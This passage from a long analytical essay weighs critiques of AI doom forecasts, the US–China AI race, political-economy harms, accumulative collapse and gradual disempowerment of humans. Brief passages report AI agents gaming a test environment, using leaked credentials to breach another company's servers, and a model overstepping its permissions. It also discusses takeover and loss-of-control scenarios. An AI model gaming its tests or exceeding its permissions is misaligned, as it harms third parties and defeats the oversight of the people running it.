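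His argument also has a limit. In the game, a country that keeps its rules still suffers s, the harm from its rival's mistakes. For most accidents s is small, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about civilian AI. But if the rival might lose control of a superintelligence, s could include everyone's death. Regulating at home would still be sensible, but the country would also need an agreement with its rival.

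### Reasons not to race

Arbel and Tokson's argument about policy would hold even if the competition were a race. They think racing rewards companies for skipping tests, or at least gives them an excuse. Racing also pushes commanders to hand decisions to machines because people are slower. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The same pressure could make a frightened government strike first.

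They also think that believing in a race can create one. Each country's spending looks aggressive to the other, which spends more in response, and both end up less secure. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of China's Tsinghua University similarly argues that the language of racing is changing how people in both countries understand their whole relationship. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing human-level AI faster could make relations between states more stable.

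They worry most about the safety of racing. They believe superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but think building it before anyone can align it would be "a race toward a brick wall". They want America to aim for AI that is more useful, reliable and safe than its competitors', and to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI as it would for drugs or cars.

So these critics of the race may still accept the doom scenario. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI. Earlier arms races carried only the first two dangers, and Rendall et al. consider any analysis that ignores the third drastically incomplete. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, also fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he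 calls the China argument "a self-serving con". He sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so he too has a side in the debate. These writers see the race as one of the most likely causes of doom, and they call it avoidable to persuade people to avoid it.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China doesn't appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and China's leaders haven't made it a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government is instead trying to win at what Ding calls diffusion. Its AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy, which should help China move away from cheap exports.

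But Chinese companies have their own aims. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China and describes growing investment in agents. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on recursive self-improvement is further along than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. The country's leaders don't sound indifferent either. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies.

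A paper on AI and global security from the Hoover Institution (2026) concludes that there are two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and that nobody has much control over either. This conclusion fits the evidence about companies better than the evidence about the Chinese state. A government can promote practical uses of AI while its companies try to build the most advanced models, and it could still use those models if it changed its mind.

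Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), likewise denied that a race to AGI had begun. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI later, so calm policy today doesn't refute him. Better evidence of a change would be a national target for AGI, a move to concentrate computing power in one state project, or a sudden end to the release of open models, which outsiders would notice within weeks.

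The gap between the two countries' models doesn't settle the question either. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though America was tightening its chip controls. Anthropic's estimate is longer, at "several months" or more. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, but low prices explain much of their popularity. A narrow gap means that China could race if it wanted to, and that America has little chance of building a lasting lead.

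What matters more for a pause is why the gap is narrow. Hyams, like Anthropic, attributes much of China's progress to distillation, which would make America's lead last longer during a slowdown. Suppose that a share k of China's progress depends on America's pace. A lead of L months then buys

L / (1 − k)

months of extra time. With a lead of six months and k at one half, America gains a year, and with k at 80% it gains two and a half. Nobody has measured k. DeepSeek's quick reply to o1 suggests that copying matters, but Chinese engineers have also found their own ways to train good models with less computing power. They would presumably look harder for new ideas if the American ones stopped coming.

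### What Chinese leaders fear

China regulates AI, though American opponents of regulation often assume it has no rules. Companies there must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. But the rules also require chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and a model can follow the Party's line perfectly and still be very hard to control. Abiri also finds that China made its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice when it dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before release, apparently to help its companies compete.

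Fear of losing control would be a stronger reason for restraint, and there are signs of it in China. In September 2026 the government published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance in case this could exceed human control. The government also released it in English, so it was partly addressing foreigners. Chinese developers have also begun to notice problems in their own systems. A security company reported that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder warns that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways.

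Others in the industry think they are too far behind to worry. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he said there had to be a balance. His remark supports the critics' claim that China isn't leading a race to superintelligence, but also shows how American warnings could encourage China to join one.

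The September meeting between Trump and Xi that led to the hotline for AI incidents also produced a plan for talks, which the two governments call by different names. Washington uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and Beijing uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

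The hotline can help only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody answers. Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. That is a good reason to insist on inspections, but a weaker reason to expect cheating on an agreement about loss of control, because a government that secretly built an AI it couldn't control would also endanger itself. The government would have to believe in that danger, though, and a company chairman who wants to catch up first may not believe in it.

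### If the race is at home

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. If China stopped all its AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have reasons to hurry, because each wants customers and investors and fears that the other will reach AGI first. The fourth link of *AI 2027* could therefore hold even without DeepCent.

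But a race inside one country is much easier to stop. Congress could impose the same tests and delays on every American company, so none would lose ground to the others. It wouldn't need Beijing's consent, missile defences or a threat to bomb data centres. American companies would risk losing part of their lead over China, but the critics' evidence suggests that this lead is short-lived and less valuable than Washington thinks, unless AI self-improvement makes it permanent.

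## Harm that builds up through companies and governments

Companies racing one another could do great damage even if no AI disobeyed its owner. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent wrote that the pressing risk today was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people expect catastrophe to come from a rogue AI when it could come from harms to society that build up slowly.

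Writers on AI ethics and political economy expect a few companies to become richer and less accountable, and workers, benefit claimants and people under police surveillance to suffer as a result. A philosopher and a group of safety researchers have worked out how gradual changes might end in catastrophe. In all of these accounts, people and institutions do the damage, without any AI having to seize power.

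### From the data centre to the warehouse floor

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mostly a marketing term for several kinds of automation. They think the people who promise salvation through AI and the people who fear extinction both exaggerate what the same machines can do. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, and traces those movements to eugenics. They include transhumanism, which advocates enhancing humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations.

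This history doesn't tell us whether superintelligence is coming, because a forecast can be right even if the ideas behind it have ugly origins. Gebru and Torres also make a stronger argument, based on engineering. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and a system meant to do everything has no intended use to test it against. Someone who fears an AI takeover could accept this argument too.

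James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that Noema published in December 2025, supplies most of a causal chain. He lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies control the computing power. Training the best models costs far more than a university can afford, and Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.
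2. Whoever pays for the computers can overrule the people who are supposed to supervise them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and employees threatened to leave in large numbers. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.
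3. The companies tell governments that AGI is inevitable, and that any delay would let someone less responsible build it first. Governments put off regulation.
4. Employers, police forces and border agencies then use AI under laws that nobody wrote with it in mind.
5. The people on the receiving end have little say. In Amazon's warehouses, O'Sullivan writes, handheld devices choose the workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind.

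Good evidence supports the second link, and Amazon is at both ends of the chain, since it owns some of the world's largest data centres as well as the warehouses. But the fifth link depends less on the first than their order suggests. O'Sullivan himself says that such systems need only "pattern matching at scale", and some of the worst cases needed even less. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. An ordinary office computer could carry out its main method, which was to take a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, as though everyone earned the same amount each fortnight.

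Breaking up the owners of the data centres would therefore leave much of this harm in place. The employer and the agency could both act on a computer's output without first having to justify it to the warehouse worker or the welfare recipient. Concentration probably matters more with newer systems. If thousands of public offices rent the same model from two or three suppliers, one flaw can affect all of them at once, and a supplier that large can refuse to explain how its product works.

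Computing power also does damage before anyone uses it to make a decision. O'Sullivan puts the pollution from Elon Musk's AI company in Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis, at 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde.

O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. This is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but not to expect that AI will stay weak. Models that find unknown flaws in software already do things that sceptics of the 2010s thought distant. O'Sullivan's remedies don't depend on how capable AI becomes. He wants workers to help decide how software manages them, citizens' assemblies to approve or reject facial recognition, and public or cooperative ownership of some computing power. He cites existing examples, such as the First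 Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which treats data about a community as something the community must collectively agree to share.

### Subsidies and exemptions

These writers see the race with China mainly as an argument that companies use to get things from governments. O'Sullivan describes how every company can justify going faster by naming someone worse, whether that is China, a rival that releases its models without safeguards, or an unknown laboratory that might make the next breakthrough. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, has a section on the "AI Arms Race 2.0". These critics don't all speak independently, since the AI Now Institute thanks Gebru, among others, for contributions and feedback. But their claim about how companies use China agrees with the lobbying study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors.

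Companies can gain exemptions from regulation. In *AI's False Gods*, the first chapter of the AI Now report, Brennan and her co-authors connect regulatory inaction with the wish to push American firms ahead in the race to AGI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how this worked under Trump. An order of January 2025 removed regulatory and financial barriers to AI development. Congress then declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in December Trump tried to block such regulation by executive order.

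The other is a subsidy, which may be a promise to absorb losses. O'Sullivan argues that private investors will keep the profits if AI succeeds, but the public will be left with the cost of the data centres, and of an industrial policy built around them, if it disappoints. Brennan and colleagues refer to the same imbalance in a chapter titled "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters even before anything fails. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 30% chance of returning $250 billion and a 70% chance of returning nothing. On average it returns $75 billion, so nobody should build it. If investors expect the government to cover half of any loss, their average return becomes

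0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 50 = $110 billion

and the project looks worthwhile to them, although society as a whole still expects to lose $25 billion. A belief that AI is too important to fail can therefore cause overbuilding without the government having spent a dollar.

So far private companies have paid for most of the construction, and a rescue is only a prediction. The political-economy account also does much more to explain why American officials talk about China than to show what they should do if China pulls ahead. O'Sullivan says the language of an arms race makes cooperation and restraint look unpatriotic, and he would accept international limits on the most dangerous research. Those limits would need China's agreement, but he doesn't explain why China would agree.

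### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan thinks forecasts of superintelligence serve the political interests of the people who make them, because companies that warn of extinction look like humanity's reluctant guardians, and lawmakers who might have protected warehouse workers spend their time on machines that don't exist. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) likewise argues that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have drawn attention away from political and economic dangers.

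O'Sullivan offers three government policies as evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour, but put its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce that focused on extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act has a section on dangers from large general-purpose models, though he acknowledges that the Act also regulates present harms.

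The American example now looks weak. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, and his administration largely dismissed worries about superintelligence. If those worries had been crowding out protections for workers, the protections should have had a better chance once the worries lost influence. Instead, the federal government tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. The same people seem to have opposed both regulation to protect workers and regulation aimed at superintelligence.

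*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides the distraction argument into two supposed steps: talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype, more investment and a larger public role for technology executives, and those effects draw attention away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment. ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, hype needn't reduce attention to present harms. The paper does allow that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could be a distraction, as could talk that dwells on imaginary systems and plays down real ones.

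Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

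This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that worrying about one thing makes people worry less about another. Reading a few headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage, but if coverage greatly changed ordinary people's concern, even a few headlines should have had some measurable effect.

The experiments can't show whether lawmakers get distracted, because a survey participant can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, while a legislative committee has to choose. It has a fixed number of hearing days, a small staff and room for perhaps one AI bill in a session, so a day spent on superintelligence leaves less time for warehouses. Lawmakers also depend on whoever turns up to advise them. O'Sullivan describes how donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, paid for research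 on AI safety and helped its supporters into government jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction. It reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question.

Limited time doesn't prove that fear of extinction distracts from present harms either. A committee may hold its first hearing on AI because of a frightening story about superintelligence, and a union can then use the hearing to talk about surveillance at work. Donors who fear extinction might never have paid for labour research, in which case their grants took no money from it.

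Experts worry about both the centralisation of power and the kind of risk that doom forecasters fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%. "Dangerous capabilities", which is much closer to what doom forecasters fear, got 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

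Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, as he thinks they have about once a year since 2023. If he is right about the pattern, researchers could test whether these fears distract policymakers from matters such as workplace surveillance. They could count the hearings, bills and budget lines on those matters in the months before and after each episode, and compare the counts with those for similar subjects unrelated to AI.

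Such a study would have to decide how to classify the breach of Hugging Face, which set off the September debate. Sinha objects to calling it a "sandbox breakout" or a case of "rogue agency", because these phrases make software sound like a person. That is a fair objection, since "rogue" draws attention away from the company that ran the test. But whatever the label, the agents used leaked credentials to get into another company's servers, and that company had to deal with the intrusion. It was a present harm of the kind that doom forecasters had warned about. OpenAI later shelved the release of a model that overstepped its permissions in tests, which is also hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing.

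### Watters's objection to "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, rejects the idea of superintelligent doom but also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk, Watters (2026) asks what changed between their book *AI Snake Oil* and their essay on normal technology. She argues that either AI began to work as advertised, which she denies, or people got used to the deception. After weeks of industry hacks, outages and scandals, she finds it strange to call any part of AI normal.

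Her deeper complaint is that the word suggests a familiar story in which technology moves in one direction, called progress, and everyone adapts. Doom forecasters tell people they have no choice, and she thinks people can take much the same message, more gently put, from a forecast of normality. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American factories after the Second World War.

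Noble's best-known case is the automation of machine tools. Engineers could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, which left the knowledge with machinists on the shop floor, or they could have programmers in an office write the instructions as numbers. The Air Force paid to develop the second method, and managers liked it because they expected it to give them more control over the work. Other kinds of machines could have spread through industry instead, but the machinists had no say in the choice.

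Watters admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous about inevitability, since they say that people can intervene at every stage between invention and everyday use. Their two titles are also compatible, because the book criticized AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, and Watters quotes them saying that the term covers a vast range of technologies. But Noble's example shows a gap in the claim that "people and institutions" can control AI. A school board that buys a tutoring program controls it in one sense, but the teachers who have to work around it do not. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality among their systemic risks, but a society could meet their standard for human control of AI while most people had no more say over it than the machinists had over their machines.

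### Many smaller harms and one collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks harms like these could threaten civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive kind, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser. Accumulative risk comes from many AI systems causing smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

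Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to others. The failure of one power station, for example, can overload its neighbours and black out a region. She applies the idea to the economy, politics and the military, and traces feedback loops between them. In one such loop, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

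Her scenario, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break in through household devices, and small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it.

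Rivalry between states makes the harm worse. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, with separate technology and competing digital currencies. Each bloc uses AI to enforce sanctions and blockades, and smaller countries have to join one or risk isolation.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to believe officials, which slows the recovery. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under conditions nobody designed them for. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

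The causal story is clear enough to dispute, which is a strength. One problem is that the trigger is too large for the theory it illustrates. Kasirzadeh's theory is that a society can become so fragile that a modest disturbance destroys it, but an attack that blacks out parts of three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too. A better illustration would start with something we survive today, such as a bad harvest or a bank failure, and show why the world of 2040 couldn't survive it.

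The scenario also needs the damage to outrun repair. Suppose new harms add h units of damage a year and society repairs a share r of the existing damage each year. The damage doesn't grow forever. It levels off at

D = h / r

If society suffers 10 units of new harm a year and repairs half the existing damage annually, total damage settles at 20 units. If it repairs only a tenth, the total settles at 100. Harms that only add up may therefore never cause collapse. Kasirzadeh's argument works best where one harm reduces society's ability to repair the others, as distrust does in her example of a blackout. It is much less clear that biased hiring software makes a power grid harder to restart.

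Kasirzadeh describes the collapse as "irreversible", and answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID showed when it spread from one region to the rest of the world. The pandemic does illustrate rapid spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because most economies were growing again within about a year. Wars fought with nuclear or biological weapons might prevent a recovery, but then the weapons would be the main reason the collapse was permanent.

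She admits that accumulative risk is hard to measure and gives no thresholds at which we should worry, so her forecast is difficult to refute before 2040. Her practical proposal is more modest and easier to accept. She wants monitors in each sector to share information, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. She also thinks people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction are wrong to treat their concerns as separate, since present harms may be how a catastrophe starts. If so, a law against manipulative chatbots would also help, in a small way, to prevent a catastrophe.

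### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which nearly everything appears to work, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which things visibly break down. It is still a full doom scenario, because humanity permanently loses its influence and may die out. The paper comes largely from people who work on AI safety. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague studies how to align complex systems, and David Krueger and David Duvenaud are both known for safety research. They aren't critics as defined here, because they reject only the assumption that doom requires a sudden takeover or a plot by AIs.

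They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Kings and dictators have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. We have never seen what institutions do when they don't need people, so we can easily overlook how much that need protects us.

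Competition could remove it. Once AI can do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't. Nobody has to want the overall result. The process then spreads:

- As wages shrink, people have less money to spend, and businesses do better by serving other AI-run businesses.
- Taxes come increasingly from the profits of AI, so governments lose a reason to educate citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their populations.
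- Automated police and armies don't refuse orders, and they can stop a protest before it starts.
- AI produces and recommends more of what people read and watch, and ideas can spread because they suit machines, even if they harm the people who hold them.

Governments, like companies, adopt AI to keep up with competitors. A state that relies on human officers and officials may fall behind one that relies on AI, so rivalry between the United States and China pushes both to hand more of this work to AI, even if neither wants a war.

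People might not notice for a long time, because they could still be rich. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages wouldn't change. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence over what happens. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers compare humans at that stage to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

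The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue.

This forecast and Kasirzadeh's would look very different to anyone living through them, but some risk researchers treat them as one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control" and models them with a single flowchart, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

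| | Decisive takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One superintelligence | Many AI systems that each do limited harm | Competition to replace people |
| What the economy looks like beforehand | Possibly booming | Unstable | Growing, perhaps very fast |
| Is there a final shock? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| How it ends | Extinction or permanent rule by AI | Civilisation breaks down | Institutions carry on without serving people |

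Stronger defences and faster repairs would help against a collapse. They would do little about disempowerment, in which the institutions never break.

A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. They give no probability of their own.

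The comparison with oil states is useful, but Norway complicates it. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the world's most responsive democracies, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, so votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that human officials still count the votes and human police still obey the courts. That is a fair answer, but it implies that automating the state matters much more than the loss of jobs.

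### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that these accounts treat people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the process. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy usually organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did.

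Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread uniformly. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies, so each may slow or redirect AI's spread in ways the United States wouldn't. He expects anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, perhaps between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced.

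Jedlička overstates the omission a little. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and her scenario includes protests and riots, although they only add to the chaos. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and argue that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. The Luddites are not an encouraging precedent either, because the power looms stayed and, as Jedlička acknowledges, the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

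But his criticism is right about the timing of resistance. Police can use AI to suppress a revolt only after the government has bought the systems and learned to rely on them. Until then, people can still vote and strike, and officials can refuse orders. The forecast therefore depends on people failing to act while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues explain this failure mainly by competition, because a country that limits AI will grow more slowly than one that doesn't.

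The strength of that pressure depends on how much faster a country grows by handing over decisions to AI. If it grew two percentage points faster each year, its economy would double relative to a more careful rival's in about 35 years. Governments already accept slower growth for the sake of clean air or early retirement, and 35 years is long enough to negotiate a treaty. With an advantage of 20 points, the doubling would take about four years, and the careful country might soon be unable to defend itself. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would make resistance much more likely to succeed, though it wouldn't rule out disempowerment.

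### Do the owners stay in charge?

Political-economy critics such as O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute argue that AI gives more power to the people who own it. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, arguing in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the owners eventually lose power too. An executive who relies on AI for every decision, and can't follow its reasoning, may be in charge in name only. As a precedent, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

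But in that example, one group of people displaced another. The entrepreneurs had their own ambitions, and nobody had built them to serve the aristocracy. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners could use them to protect their own position, and the likely outcome is rule by a few very rich people. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because a collection of obedient systems can still drift away from what people want. They are surely right about people in general, since an AI that obeys a landlord offers little to the tenant, but their argument is less convincing when applied to the owners.

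The choice of policy depends on who ends up with the power. If a few owners do, old remedies apply, such as competition law, taxes, unions and public ownership. If nobody does, transferring Microsoft's computers to a government or a cooperative would only change who gradually loses control of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AIs may own, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but they regard these as stopgaps and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

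Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect this harm. The most familiar measure is labour's share of GDP, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. If AI took over most office work and the share barely moved, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument. A steep fall would be harder to interpret, because the money might be going to human shareholders, as the political-economy critics expect. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many major decisions companies leave mainly to AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track both.

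## Scenarios written in reply, and whether critics owe one

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group described step by step how they think catastrophe could arrive slowly. People who expect no catastrophe have rarely described the future they expect in that much detail. The *AI 2027* team has been asking them to do so since April 2025, but some critics think they have no obligation to.

### The invitation and the answer to it

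Near the start of *AI 2027*, the team invites readers to "debate and counter this scenario". It has published two versions of its prize offer. In one, it promised $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In the other, still online after 22 November 2025, it said only that it was planning to give out prizes. It isn't clear whether anyone won one. The team didn't want entries only from optimists, since one of its three examples of good enough work was a story titled *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

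The team also asked sceptics to bet against it. In a post about reactions to *AI 2027*, the team complained that most of the bets sceptics offered depended on whether AI would improve itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. These sceptics doubted one part of the scenario, which they could do without having a scenario of their own.

Steve Newman, who writes about AI, did the same in more depth. The team had estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, but only a year or so with it. Newman put the necessary speedup at about 250 times and objected that every part of the research would have to speed up by roughly that much. His reason was Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If 1% of the work stayed at its old speed, the whole could never go more than 100 times faster. This objection doesn't depend on whether Newman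 can predict what 2030 will look like.

The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AIs outdo the best human researchers at everything, no task has to stay at human speed, so the bottleneck that matters is computing power for experiments. He thought better research judgement might get over 100 times as much out of the same computers. A rival scenario wouldn't help settle this dispute, which is about one number.

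Kokotajlo has answered some objections by asking the critic to write a scenario. One of his defenders compared such critics to people who never help decorate a shared room, then complain when someone else does it. But someone who is allergic to the new plants has a fair complaint whether or not they can decorate. A scenario takes weeks to write, so a critic who has spotted a real mistake may say nothing if they are expected to write one.

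Critics have more to explain when they recommend a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly refuse to describe the world of 2035 while they are only disputing a forecast. But they also advise governments to choose resilience over nonproliferation, and that is good advice only if the defences will be ready in time. They therefore owe a rough account, though not a full scenario, of what they expect under each policy and what happens if they are wrong.

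### What uncertainty permits

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In 2024 they argued that such an estimate could come from past cases, a tested theory or judgement. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can use tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases and no accepted theory of how it would happen, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. They can't show that they are good at judging events this rare.

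A small calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the second is right, the chance is 90%. Seeing none of them happen would therefore favour the second forecaster only weakly, although a tenfold difference in risk could decide whether an expensive law is worth having.

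This counts against low estimates as much as high ones, so a minister who can't rely on Yudkowsky's 95% can't rely on the median sceptic's 0.12% either. Doing nothing is also a policy, and it depends on an expectation even if nobody puts a number on it.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued about this in March 2023. Cowen wrote that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, and concluded that we should go ahead, partly because he didn't want China to lead. Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which moves from "we can't know what will happen" to "it will be fine". He pointed out that if an alien spaceship were approaching the Earth, our ignorance about its passengers would be no comfort.

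Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe. But ignorance doesn't show that stopping is safer either, since we are also uncertain about what a pause would do. Cowen's remark about China is a brief forecast that if America holds back, China won't, and the world will be worse off. His case for going ahead depends heavily on that forecast, which he could have set out and defended.

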